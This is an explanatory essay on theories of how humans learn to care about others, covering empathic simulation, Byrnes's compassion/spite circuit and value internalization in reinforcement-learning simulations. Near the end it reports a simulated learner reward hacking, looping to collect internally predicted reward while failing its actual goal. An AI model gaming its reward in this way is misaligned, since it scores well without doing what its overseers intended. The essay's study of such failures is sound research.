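A separate argument is that people predict others by using their own brains as models, since nobody could work out from scratch how a human brain will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Sympathetic Minds* that people do this by making their own brains behave like the other person's. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* took the argument further, saying that it is efficient to simulate someone on the brain one already has. According to the commenter, the simulation sets off some of the same bodily reactions and goals, which leads to similar feelings.

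The argument from prediction requires the girl to run the boy's situation through her own feelings or decisions. Millidge's argument could apply even if she never imagines being him, provided that she represents his pain and her own in a similar way.

There is now direct evidence that people do this at least some of the time. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, had participants choose repeatedly between a small sure payoff and a gamble for a larger one. One group mostly saw gambles with good odds and the other mostly saw poor ones. Middling odds should look worse after a run of good odds than after a run of poor ones. Participants then predicted what somebody else would choose. The group used to poor odds expected an average person to accept more gambles than the other group expected, because the participants' own distorted valuations had affected their predictions.

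The same thing happened when they predicted the choices of a cautious person, but not those of someone who liked risk. Participants' own willingness to gamble was also related to their predictions for the average and cautious people, but not for the risk-lover. Participants' greater similarity to the cautious person did not fully explain the difference. Oddly, the distortion was weaker in a control experiment where participants kept choosing for themselves. So people seem to rely on their own decision-making more when predicting some people than others. This fits the common experience of finding it hard to imagine being certain people, but the experiment was about gambles and did not test whether simulating someone makes people care about them.

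Brain imaging shows a similar overlap for rewards. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, describes studies in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in judging value, responded both when people received something good and when they saw others receive it. The ventral striatum, a deeper region, may respond more to one's own rewards. A meta-analysis cited in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) found that the prefrontal region tracks reward prediction errors regardless of who gets the reward. In an experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, discussed in *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action*, it also tracked the reward prediction errors that people simulated for another person, while a different part of the prefrontal cortex tracked surprise at the other person's actions.

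These findings seem to match the shared and self terms in the formula. But each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so one region could contain separate groups for self and other. And someone trying to outwit another person would also need to track what that person found rewarding.

### Adding simulation to the shard account

Suppose the girl sees the boy crying and simulates some of what he feels. Because of spillover, her reward model gives the scene a low value and the thought of him calm again a higher one. Offering the toy now looks attractive. She offers it, he smiles, and the smile triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens what was active just before, including her simulation of his distress and her response to it. The next time a child cries, she is more likely to simulate how that child feels and do something about it.

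Spillover could therefore provide the first desire to help, which Piccinini and Schulz said reward could not produce. It also makes her more likely to be thinking about the boy's feelings when the reward comes, so that those thoughts get some of the credit.

Simulation may even provide some of the reward. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), 49 people repeatedly chose between acquaintances they felt neutral about and imagined a scene with the one they chose. The scene was pleasant 80% of the time for some acquaintances and 30% for others. Participants came to choose the first group more often and to like them more, though they had only imagined the scenes. Rescorla and Wagner's model described their choices better than the alternatives, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction errors.

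A child who vividly imagines a classmate cheering up might learn from it in the same way. However, in the experiment's pleasant scenes, the good things happened to the participant, such as an acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday. Dabas and colleagues showed that people can learn from imagined rewards, but not that imagining another person's happiness is rewarding.

The same learning can also make a child less caring. If simulating the boy's distress is unpleasant and looking away ends it, the relief reinforces looking away. One reader of Millidge's essay compared this to eating hamburgers while avoiding thoughts of how the meat is made, because the reader expected the sight to be disgusting. Another reader, commenting on Byrnes's reply, pointed out that one can ignore the feelings of people who have no power with almost no consequences for oneself. A child in a busy nursery can usually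 walk away from a crying classmate, but an upset mother is harder to ignore. Whether simulation leads to helping may depend a good deal on whether helping is the easiest way to make the bad feeling stop.

### Simulation without sympathy

Accurately simulating another person can also help someone be cruel to them. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who is very good at imagining another person's point of view and uses this to capture and torture him.

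In everyday competition, too, people can react to a feeling they simulate in someone else without sharing it. A player who turns a strategy game around at the last minute may picture the opponent's dismay and chuckle. The same player may pity an outmatched opponent who is trying hard, but that pity differs from what the opponent feels. Such reactions need not depend only on how the other person behaves. Byrnes imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased even if she were alone and he never saw her again, so his pleasure comes from how he believes she feels.

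The formula cannot produce this reaction as it stands. The girl learned w(shared) from her own falls, so it is negative, and anybody else's fall must have a negative value too. To allow for rivals, the shared part needs another factor:

V = g · w(shared) · shared features + w(self) · self features

Here g depends on who the other person is and what is going on between them. If g is 1 for a friend, the friend's fall has a value of −0.5, as before. If g is 0 for a stranger, the stranger's fall doesn't matter to her. If g is −1 for a rival, the rival's fall has a value of +0.5.

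Millidge essentially added this factor in his answer to Byrnes. He suggested that the brain passes the spillover signal to another region, which detects whether it concerns a friend or an enemy and then produces reward or its opposite. Shared happiness and pleasure in another's misfortune would both depend on the same signal. Heyes similarly describes a second, controlled stage, in which a person weighs a feeling caught from someone else against the context, the relationship and how past actions turned out. This may lead them either to comfort the other person or to hurt them.

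This is a reasonable answer, and it fits the adolescents whose early response to the other side's suffering faded. But accepting it means abandoning much of the claim that care follows automatically from the brain's design. The torturer and the nurse may have the same simulation and the same w(shared), and the difference between them is in g. Yudkowsky made this distinction from the start. He used "empathy" for predicting another mind with one's own and "sympathy" for being glad or hurt along with it, which he thought evolution had added, probably beginning with relatives. In his view, empathy leads easily to sympathy in humans, and does so by default. A mind of another design, such as an AI that modelled people in a separate program, might never develop sympathy.

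If g is learned, a child has to learn from her rewards whose pain should matter, and she could as easily learn to enjoy other people's pain. If g is inborn, the brain needs circuits that can tell a friend from an enemy. Byrnes asked Millidge how the brain region he had proposed would make that distinction.

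## Care as the product of inborn social rewards

Byrnes thinks an innate social drive gives primary reward when another person seems to be doing well, if that person registers as a friend. Without such a drive, he expects a child to unlearn spillover, much as someone who mistakes tofu for feta soon stops expecting it to taste like cheese.

He agrees with Pope and Turner on much of this. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify, including those that make food rewarding to a hungry animal. Credit assignment then turns rewards into wants, as in the juice story. He disagrees with Pope and Turner about how much those inborn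 circuits have to do with other people.

Byrnes's case for elaborate social circuits starts from the wish to be liked. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he observes that children crave admiration from a remarkably young age, even when it gets them nothing. He sees the same wish in adults, and says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. He believes the wish exists in every culture but varies in strength, and that some psychopaths lack it. He thinks this variation suggests an innate drive, like hunger or sensitivity to pain, rather than a learned strategy such as scratching an itch with the fingernails, which nearly everybody picks up. Researchers have also found groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus that control social behaviour.

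The rodent findings show that such circuits can exist. The other arguments are weaker, because learned tastes also vary between people, and a baby whose parents' delight has always come with food and comfort could learn very early to want admiration. These arguments also concern wanting to be liked rather than caring about somebody. Byrnes connects the two by deriving both from the same circuit.

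### Concepts without labels

Suppose Rita says something about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The insult has to set off an inborn reaction, even though the listener learned every concept he needs to understand it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The same difficulty underlies Turner's argument about genes, but Byrnes treats it as a puzzle that evolution must have solved. He admits that a critic could conclude instead that the cortex does not start out random.

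To learn the connection, the brain needs a signal to learn from. Byrnes uses goslings to show where one could come from. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby, normally its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector fires at anything roughly mother-like and trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment. A few hours later the training stops for good, leaving a predictor that responds to one particular goose. Its output runs along a pathway set by genes, so other inborn circuits can use it to reward staying close. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise and says he has not studied the research on imprinting closely.

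A playmate's sadness is harder to ground in this way. A frown detector might provide the training signal, but Byrnes doubts that inborn reactions to facial expressions are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He proposes instead that the brain trains the predictor on the person's own feelings, the only ones it can measure directly.

### From her own sadness to his

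The mechanism begins with crude detectors of other people. The brainstem has circuits that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk, just as it has circuits that respond to scuttling spiders. Byrnes is confident about this step because almost all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, for instance when they mate, fight or huddle together.

He calls the next component a short-term predictor. It learns by something like the delta rule, but its target is a brainstem reaction instead of a reward. When a spider makes a girl jump, the predictor strengthens its links to what was on her mind, such as the spider's shape or the word "spider". Later, its output can set off the reaction without a spider in view, so she shudders when a friend warns her of one behind her. The detectors of people also have predictors, so thinking about an absent boy can have some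 of the same effects as seeing him.

Other predictors learn about the girl's own feelings. Her cortex senses the state of her body (interoception) and forms concepts of feelings from it. Her brainstem has signals for pleasure, displeasure and arousal, and a predictor learns which of the cortex's concepts accompany which signal. Byrnes compares the predictor to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers train to find a concept in a network's activity. He proposes that the predictor learns only while the girl is paying attention to her own body. When she is absorbed in a story about a furious knight, her concept of rage is active although she is not in a rage, and learning then would link the concept to the wrong signals.

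Then the crying boy catches her eye. The detectors trigger a reflex that pulls her attention towards him and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Byrnes first called this reflex the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species) and renamed it the social attention reflex in 2026. While it lasts, her concepts of feelings no longer have to match what she feels and instead settle into whatever fits her thoughts about the boy. Her concept of sadness becomes active, and the predictor that learned from her own sadness responds. An inborn gate lets this response through only during the reflex, so the brainstem receives a signal that somebody else seems unhappy.

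This is a very limited kind of empathic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, like recognising a chair, and does not require the girl to imagine being the boy. It also covers only feelings. If she works out that he is looking at a saxophone, her brainstem cannot use that information, because it has no inborn reaction to saxophones.

Turning learning off at the right moments also keeps the signal from fading, which is what Byrnes predicts would happen to spillover. Suppose the predictor's output is −0.5 when another child falls and the girl feels nothing bad herself. If the predictor kept learning from such falls at a rate of 0.1, its output would shrink to −0.45 after one fall and to about −0.17 after ten. At a rate of zero, it stays at −0.5.

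A reader objected that attention is not selective enough to explain what the girl learns to fear. When a spider appears in a dark corner, her cortex is also representing the corner, the person beside her and her clothes, so she should come to fear them all. Byrnes replied that fewer things are active at once than the objection assumes, that attention moves about ten times a second, and that the reflex keeps it mostly on the spider. The reader then imagined a spider landing on an old exercise bike in a basement. Anyone watching the spider would also be attending to the bike, but people do not learn to fear exercise bikes this way.

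Byrnes conceded that attention would not separate the two, and argued that people do learn a little fear of the bike. The credit is spread across that bike, that basement and that light, so a different bike in a bright gym produces too little fear to notice. Spiders on five bikes in five places would produce a noticeable fear of bikes, which uneventful encounters with bikes would wear away. This is a fair answer for spiders, and it matches how the delta rule treats features that sometimes appear apart. The circuit for other people's feelings needs a similar defence. If the girl is miserable about a lost doll when she glances at a cheerful boy, and some of her own misery gets through the gate, her brainstem will register him as unhappy. Such errors should largely cancel out over many glances in different moods, unless her moods tend to correlate with his.

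### The compassion/spite circuit

A signal that the boy is unhappy does not yet give the girl a reason to help him. Byrnes adds a factor for whether he is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much seems to be at stake. Together these make up what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. He draws it as a diagram, but the main idea fits in a formula:

R = a · g · s

R is the primary reward, and s is how pleased the other person seems, negative if they seem displeased. The term g is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, like the factor that Millidge's account needed. The term a is the jump in arousal on noticing the person, which Byrnes takes as a measure of the stakes. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but most people react more strongly to the boss's mood. If s is −0.5 and g is 1 for both, and a is 1 for the neighbour and 2 for the boss, the neighbour's displeasure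 gives a reward of −0.5 and the boss's gives −1.

Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy factor is inborn but that experience helps set it. If thoughts of the boy regularly coincide with something good, such as the snacks he shares, the factor shifts towards "friend" for him. Byrnes expects many other influences and says he is hazy about the details, so this only partly answers his own question.

The factor can also change quickly. One reader pointed out that people sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes suggested that the soldier feels like an enemy or a friend depending on what one notices about him, and that this can switch within a second or two. His example was a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan's killings and ends by admiring his leadership. The reader proposed testing this by recording people's facial muscles while prompting them to alternately admire and condemn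 the same person. Byrnes doubted that the test would settle anything, since he could easily explain either result. The account is hard to refute because the factor can flip at any moment and nobody can measure it.

The same circuit is supposed to produce the wish to be liked. Other people set off the reflex most strongly when they look at the girl, turn to face her or call her name. At those moments they are usually thinking about her, so the pleasure or displeasure her brainstem registers in them is often about her. *Social drives 1* (November 2025) therefore sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams.

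| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: she wants him to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: she wants him to like her and think well of what she does |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

When the girl's toy stops the boy crying, she feels relief. After helping, people often feel better than they did before they noticed the problem, and Byrnes attributes this extra pleasure to approval. Sympathy and approval would therefore usually occur together, making it harder to tell which one taught a child to help.

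How much of each reward a person gets depends on what sets off the reflex. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact. Most of her rewards come when somebody is thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be happy. He guesses that thrill-seekers and others with generally low arousal tend to be like her, but he has not checked.

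### Which parts have evidence

According to the preprint of May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* draws on research into crude visual detectors in the superior colliculus (part of the brainstem), learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's influence on attention and on how fast other regions learn. These findings support the components of Byrnes's account, but the way he fits them together is conjecture. He is sure of the detectors, the predictors and the division of the brain into two subsystems, and fairly confident about how people read each other's feelings. He calls the compassion/spite circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

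Nobody has located the neurons for the social attention reflex or for "friend" and "enemy". Byrnes guesses that they are in or near the hypothalamus, and that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. Researchers could look for the reflex by finding the brainstem's face detector and following its connections.

Experiments on rats fit the proposal but can be explained without it. Rats will choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helps another rat, and they free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it. But Byrnes points out that rats could simply find the sound of a contented squeak rewarding, without reading another rat's feelings. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, although the spiteful half of the circuit should make them do so.

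### Caring about someone out of sight

If the girl's care depended on seeing the boy's face, she could end it by shutting her eyes. Byrnes uses another example about spiders to explain why this does not usually work.

Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider hidden behind the sofa. Suppose that only this detector could produce negative reward. A girl who saw a spider and closed her eyes would still feel uneasy for a while, because a hidden spider resembles a visible one in her world model. But she would get no negative reward while her eyes were closed, so she would learn that hidden spiders are fine. The generalization here is downstream of the reward signal, so it affects what she expects, and experience soon corrects it.

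Byrnes thinks brains also generalize upstream of the reward signal. A predictor trained by the spider detector feeds into the circuit that produces reward, so a person who merely believes there is a spider behind the sofa gets real negative reward. Her expectation of negative reward is then correct, so she has nothing to unlearn. The predictor itself often doesn't fade, because the brainstem adopts the prediction as its own reaction and there is then no prediction error.

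Sympathy would work the same way. When the girl believes a friend is ill in bed, that thought is unpleasant, and the thought of him cheering up is rewarding. In the smile-detector story, she was rewarded for making him a card only once she saw him smile. In Byrnes's account, she gets some reward as soon as she imagines him opening it, and credit assignment can strengthen the idea of making cards for friends who are ill. The account also better explains the man who realises years later that his joke humiliated a friend. The realisation is itself punishing, so he can learn from it without anyone reproaching him.

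Rewards for thoughts are weaker than rewards for what people see in front of them. Byrnes uses this to explain why a report of a distant earthquake moves people so little, since it reaches the reward circuit only through several steps of generalization. He also argues that the girl could not reward herself all day by imagining that everyone is happy, because people cannot believe whatever they like. Prediction, not reward, shapes the world model, though people can influence their beliefs indirectly by choosing what to look at and which excuses to accept.

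### Looking away

Because that influence is indirect, the account predicts, as Millidge's does, that people will sometimes avoid thinking about a friend's suffering instead of helping. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail, most of which correspond to a part of the formula.

A person can escape sympathy by not thinking about the sufferer. She can also look at him without reacting to him as a person, for example by dwelling on his deformities instead of his face, or by thinking of him as an automaton. In both cases the gate stays shut. She can come to see him as an enemy, which makes g negative, or as unimportant, which makes a small. Or she can persuade herself that he is doing fine, so that s is no longer negative. Byrnes thinks people are motivated to do all of these, and he cites indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of sympathy failing. On this view, people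 can dehumanize others to escape sympathy, as well as because they lack it.

Byrnes is puzzled that people keep paying attention to someone else's suffering. He suggests that they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, that anxiety draws their attention back to the problem, and that love and an interest in other people have their own brain circuits. If he is right, sympathy reward is not enough to produce dependable care, which also depends a good deal on approval.

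Sympathy can also be excessive or misdirected. People worry about teddy bears, and Byrnes puts Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA in the same category. More seriously, the circuit responds to how people seem to feel rather than to their welfare. By itself, it would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people care what the friend would think of them.

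### Differences from the smile detector

Pope and Turner's account and Byrnes's both start from crude inborn detectors and rely on learned concepts to turn the resulting rewards into concern for a person. But Pope and Turner's smile detector rewards a particular facial expression, whereas Byrnes's detectors register only that a person is there, and the rest comes from what the girl has learned about feelings. A voice or a touch can trigger the reflex as well as a face can, so his account has less trouble explaining how people born blind come to care about others.

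This account also better explains why an adult would take scissors away from a toddler. The toddler's anger still discourages the adult, but the thought of him with a cut hand is punishing too, even if the adult has no other reason to care about his safety. Spite needs no separate explanation, because the same circuit produces it when g is negative.

Byrnes's account gains these advantages by assuming much more inborn machinery. It requires a reflex, a gate, precise control over when predictors learn, and a factor for friend and enemy, while Pope and Turner's requires little more than a smile detector. Forced smiles are one case that could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the boy smiles only to get rid of the girl, and she knows it. A smile detector would reward her anyway, and she might learn to keep pestering children until they smiled. Byrnes's circuit would give her no sympathy reward,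 because she thinks he is still unhappy.

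## Care as a value taught by other people's feedback

In Byrnes's account, dependable care already relies a good deal on the wish for approval. The fourth account treats other people's responses as the main source of care. When the girl hands the boy a toy, he smiles, his mother thanks her and the teacher calls her kind. When she snatches one, the teacher scolds her and the other children stop sharing with her. She meets similar responses at home, at school and later at work, until something within her keeps the behaviour going without them, a change called internalization. The account has to explain why other people's responses reward her in the first place, and what sustains the behaviour when nobody responds.

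### Why kindness might pay

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that the right surroundings could make a young animal value others' well-being without any special circuit. If the young can rarely look after themselves, other animals' well-being predicts their own. A healthy mother is more likely to feed her child, and a child who smiles at her may be more likely to get fed. A reward model trained only on food and comfort would learn to give the mother's well-being a positive value. Unlike spillover, this value correctly predicts the child's own food and comfort, so experience will not remove it while the child remains dependent.

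The commenter thought that kindness continues to be rewarded in almost every adult setting. Someone who moves from a religious community to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but being nice still does. The commenter also argued that many psychopaths learned their behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness brought them nothing, and that they can behave well in stable surroundings with strong feedback. This is weak evidence, because abusive parents also pass on their genes. The commenter accepted that the process might need some inborn help to get started, such as a tendency to find smiles rewarding or an instinct to care for infants.

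Being kind out of self-interest is not the same as caring about others. Byrnes replied that people who are kind for that reason will stop when their situation changes. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, offered a reason why they might not. In a well-run society, he argued, hurting people is usually against even a psychopath's interests. Theft is illegal, for example, so people have to earn money by doing something useful for others. Most people learn this and come to oppose violence and theft in general. They hold this as a moral principle ("hurting people is wrong") rather than a practical rule about their own interests, so they keep to it when their incentives suddenly change. Over a longer time, new conditions would produce new principles. Barnett expects that if slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, most people would end up believing it was wrong.

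Many useful rules never become moral ones. People avoid shredding their banknotes, but they don't think of this as a virtue. Barnett's first guess is that people moralise the rules that others teach them to see as moral. He also suspects a deeper reason, that rules are most likely to become moral when they matter for earning trust. For example, a neighbour will more readily leave her things with someone who thinks stealing is wrong than with someone who merely finds it unprofitable.

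This explains why people avoid harming others better than it explains why they help them. A girl who believes that snatching toys is wrong can still walk past a crying boy without feeling guilty. Barnett does think people's concern for others is real. He believes that most people who oppose a distant genocide care about the victims, but that few would give up much to stop it, because they care far more about themselves, their families and their friends.

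### Why approval works as a reward

Scolding teaches a child only if she dislikes being scolded. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, gives two reasons why humans would have come to find approval rewarding and disapproval punishing.

The first is that learning only from the consequences of one's actions can be dangerous. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, whereas a scolding would only upset her. Consequences are also hard to trace to their causes. If a crop fails, the cause could be the farmer's technique, the seed, the soil or the weather. An experienced adult can frown as soon as a child drops corn kernels in the wrong place, which makes credit assignment, or working out which action led to the result, much easier. Feedback would help teach kindness in the same way, because a teacher can show disapproval as soon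 as a child is selfish, while the child may not lose her friends until months later.

The second reason is reputation. People who often move camp cannot carry many possessions, so the good opinion of others may be the most valuable thing they have. Natural selection probably favoured people who were sensitive to what others thought of them.

Both arguments require the feedback to be fairly honest, since a rival could praise bad farming. According to the paper, people's interests were partly aligned even in very simple groups. A father gains nothing by teaching his own child to farm badly. When early humans hunted together, everyone could see who took more than a fair share and had a reason to object.

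The paper proposes that general learning, in the right social surroundings, can make approval a reinforcer, so its account doesn't require a circuit like Byrnes's that makes approval rewarding from birth. It treats a norm only as a regularity in behaviour that approval sustains, and so leaves open how people internalize norms.

### Learning to enjoy someone else's joy

Praise can teach a child to help without changing how she feels about the person she helps. In the 1960s, the psychologist Justin Aronfreed proposed how experience could change her feelings too. If other people's signs of joy regularly accompany a child's own pleasure, those signs become pleasant in themselves. She can then find it rewarding to make somebody happy, even if nobody thanks her. Aronfreed tested this idea in experiments with children.

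The delta rule shows how this could work. Suppose that whenever the girl's mother laughs, she hugs the girl, and that each hug gives the girl a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sound of laughter has a weight of 0.1 after the first hug and about 0.65 after the tenth. If the boy's laugh sounds different enough to activate the same feature at only half strength, it has a value of about 0.33 to her, although he has never hugged her. When her toy makes him laugh, credit assignment strengthens whatever she was thinking as she offered it.

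Laughter has become a learned reinforcer, and it can serve the purpose that Pope and Turner gave to an inborn smile detector, even in a child born blind. But it shares the smile detector's weakness, because a forced laugh would also be rewarding. The same learning can produce spite. If a girl often wins games against a boy who sulks when he loses, she may start to enjoy his disappointment because it regularly coincides with her pleasure.

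Similar pairings underlie Heyes's account of how people catch other people's feelings. Western infants spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with the caregivers who copy them, and mothers copy anger and sadness as well as happiness. A mother who looks sad when her baby is sad shows the baby what sadness looks like. The pairings continue after infancy, as when a football fan sees other fans wince when she is disappointed and punch the air when she is elated. The feedback that matters here is seeing others express the feeling one has, rather than being praised or blamed.

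Heyes argues against the common view that evolution gave humans and some other animals an inborn mechanism for matching feelings. If the mechanism is learned, it should appear in any animal that can learn associations and notices others' emotions while feeling the same ones. Researchers have reported emotional contagion in birds, pigs and even ants. Dogs also catch feelings from humans, which Heyes explains by their shared experiences, such as loud noises that startled both dog and owner or visitors who pleased them both.

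She also disputes the evidence from newborns. Researchers tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks, and found no sign that newborns imitate. Newborns do reliably cry when they hear crying, which is harder for her to explain, although a baby who has already cried has had a chance to link the sound with distress.

Children of depressed mothers receive less of this copying and are less empathic, as Heyes would expect. However, these children may differ from others in their genes or in how much stress they face at home. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy. But she argues that twin studies measure a mix of catching a feeling, understanding it and reacting to it, so the genes could be affecting something else, such as a child's interest in other people.

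The girl could feel the boy's distress herself and still leave instead of comforting him. At Heyes's second, controlled stage, other people's thanks for her past help could lead her to comfort him.

### A model of internalization

Children keep doing much of what their parents taught them even when their parents are no longer there to reward it. An ordinary reinforcement learner should lose the behaviour once the rewards stop. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) reproduced this loss in a simulation and then tried to prevent it.

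Their learner is a red arrow on a grid of five squares by five, which also contains a green square and three obstacles in random places. It can turn or move forward, and it has 20 steps in each episode. Moving forward costs 0.045. The environment gives no reward for reaching the green square, but a simulated caregiver gives 0.4. The learner tries to maximise

U = R_e + R_s

where R_e is the reward from the environment (here only the cost of moving) and R_s is the reward from the caregiver. Ignoring a slight discount for later rewards, a route with five moves forward is worth 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175. Without the caregiver it is worth −0.225, so the learner would do better to turn on the spot.

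As expected, the ordinary learner steadily improved while the caregiver was there. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, the learner's success rate soon fell to zero. A learner whose caregiver stayed kept improving until its performance was close to the best possible.

They then added a second network, the internalized social reward model. It is a reward model that learns only from the caregiver. While she is present, the program stores her rewards, and the network learns to predict them from the situation and the action. When she is gone, its predictions replace them:

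U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, and R_i is the reward the network predicts. With this addition, the learner whose caregiver left went on reaching the green square as often as the learner whose caregiver stayed. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the network's error to about a tenth.

Persistence alone could be habit, so a second experiment is more informative. The caregiver raised the learner in grids with one obstacle and then left, and the learner had to cope with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared this learner, which had the internal model, with two others. A "frozen" learner used only what it had learned with one obstacle, which is roughly how a habit would work. An "oracle" still received the caregiver's real rewards in the new grids. The learner with the internal model did significantly better than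 the frozen one and did not differ significantly from the oracle. It also beat the frozen learner on all but one of several layouts that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner picked by hand, and on that one every version was already doing as well as possible.

The internal model helps because recognising a good outcome is easier than knowing how to reach it. In a new grid, the old route may be blocked, but the green square looks the same. Similarly, a girl who has learned that it is good when a friend cheers up can try a joke if the toy doesn't help.

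### Rewards for someone else's success

In the experiment closest to altruism, the caregiver rewarded the red learner only when another player, a green arrow, reached the green square. The green player headed for the square whenever it could find a path, and otherwise stayed where it was. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built each grid so that a boulder cut the green player off from the square, and only the red learner could pick up the boulder and move it.

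The learner found out how to help while the caregiver was present, and she left after 2,400 episodes. Without the internal model, the learner soon stopped helping, but with the model it kept clearing the path, even in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they act altruistically.

Internalization can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data in the original one-player task, the learner's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less often. The model had learned to predict reward in the wrong places, and the learner moved in loops to collect it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure was for. A child who had received too little feedback might likewise feel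 pleased with herself for acts that help nobody.

What the caregiver rewards matters as well as how often she rewards it. A real parent would probably praise a child as soon as the child moved the boulder, since the child's part was then over. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their learner, if rewarded at that point, would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid this mistake, a child has to work out why her parent is pleased. The simulation avoids it by rewarding only the final outcome.

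### Compliance or care

One objection is that this account explains obedience rather than care. The girl does what adults have rewarded, and an inner voice now stands in for the adults. Whether the objection is right depends on what she ends up valuing.

In the boulder task, the learner values a state of the grid in which the green player is on the green square. It works for this outcome even when no caregiver is there to approve, so the value is more than a wish for approval. It also helps in grids it has not seen before, so the value isn't tied to one fixed sequence of moves. Piccinini and Schulz would call a child who valued another child's happiness in this way a nonclassical altruist, because reward had taught her to want another's good as an end.

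But the learner has no reason to value the green player's good. During training, the green player got what it wanted exactly when the green arrow was on the green square. If the player decided to head for a blue square instead, a helper that cared about the player would clear the new path, but nothing in this learner's training favours doing so. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not test this case. If the caregiver had been cruel and rewarded the learner for trapping the green player, the learner could have internalized that just as well.

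So the model explains how a taught goal can outlast the teacher, but whether that goal is a caring one depends on the teacher and the child's concepts. Children have an advantage here, because they can represent how another person feels. If an adult says "look, he's happy now" just as the reward arrives, the child is more likely to credit the reward to the boy's feelings than if the adult says "good girl", which directs her attention to herself.

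The model also makes two important assumptions. First, it adds the caregiver's reward directly to what the learner maximises, so social approval is rewarding from the start. Second, it treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. The internal model lasts because it learns only from rewards given while she is present. If a child's brain instead treated every unthanked kindness as a reward of zero, the delta rule would gradually erase the prediction.

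### Newer simulations

The caregiver in the grid is a simple rule that gives a reward of 0.4. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) instead uses real caregivers' responses, taken from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children, to train four reward models. Each model predicts one aspect of how a caregiver would respond to what a child has just said. The paper then freezes these models and uses them to train a language model. It studies grammar, but researchers could use the same design to find out what real parents' reactions to sharing or hitting would teach.

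The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts towards people. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and simulates its upbringing. People in a small world ask for water, and a "child" network can either serve them or earn reward from a task of its own. It gets a token of thanks worth 3 for serving clean water to the right person. It learns what is acceptable from what happens to the person, not from the thanks. The outcome scores 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a request left unmet and 0 for poisoning.

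A "mother" network evaluates each action that the child network proposes, blocks the harmful ones and carries out a correct action instead. The child network learns to reproduce these evaluations, which take into account later harm as well as immediate harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, continuing with its own task harms nobody at that moment but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so the only acceptable action is to replace the water at once.

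Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the other person, changing the definition of harm does not change what it learns. Such a learner cannot pick up care just by getting better at its own task. Balogh also found that when the mother network learned mainly from what the child network currently did, its error appeared to be about one in a million but was 13–27% over all possible situations and actions. Training the mother network on actions the child network had not chosen closed this gap. Parents who respond only to what their child does may leave similar gaps.

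After the mother left, networks with the full set of protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. This did not require a desire to help, because the learned judgements act as a veto that removes unacceptable actions, and the network's own reward decides among the rest. Balogh compares this to a child playing a video game when somebody asks for a glass of water. In the child's place, the network would stop playing however much reward the game offered, because the veto rules out carrying on.

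## Whether learned care lasts once it stops paying

A girl who has learned to enjoy other children's happiness will see many happy children who bring her no food, comfort or thanks. If her brain keeps lowering its expectations whenever a reward fails to arrive, her enjoyment ought to fade. Byrnes raises this problem against Millidge's view that care starts as spillover, but it also applies to the view that people can learn lasting concern from smiles or praise.

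### Tofu, feta and hugs

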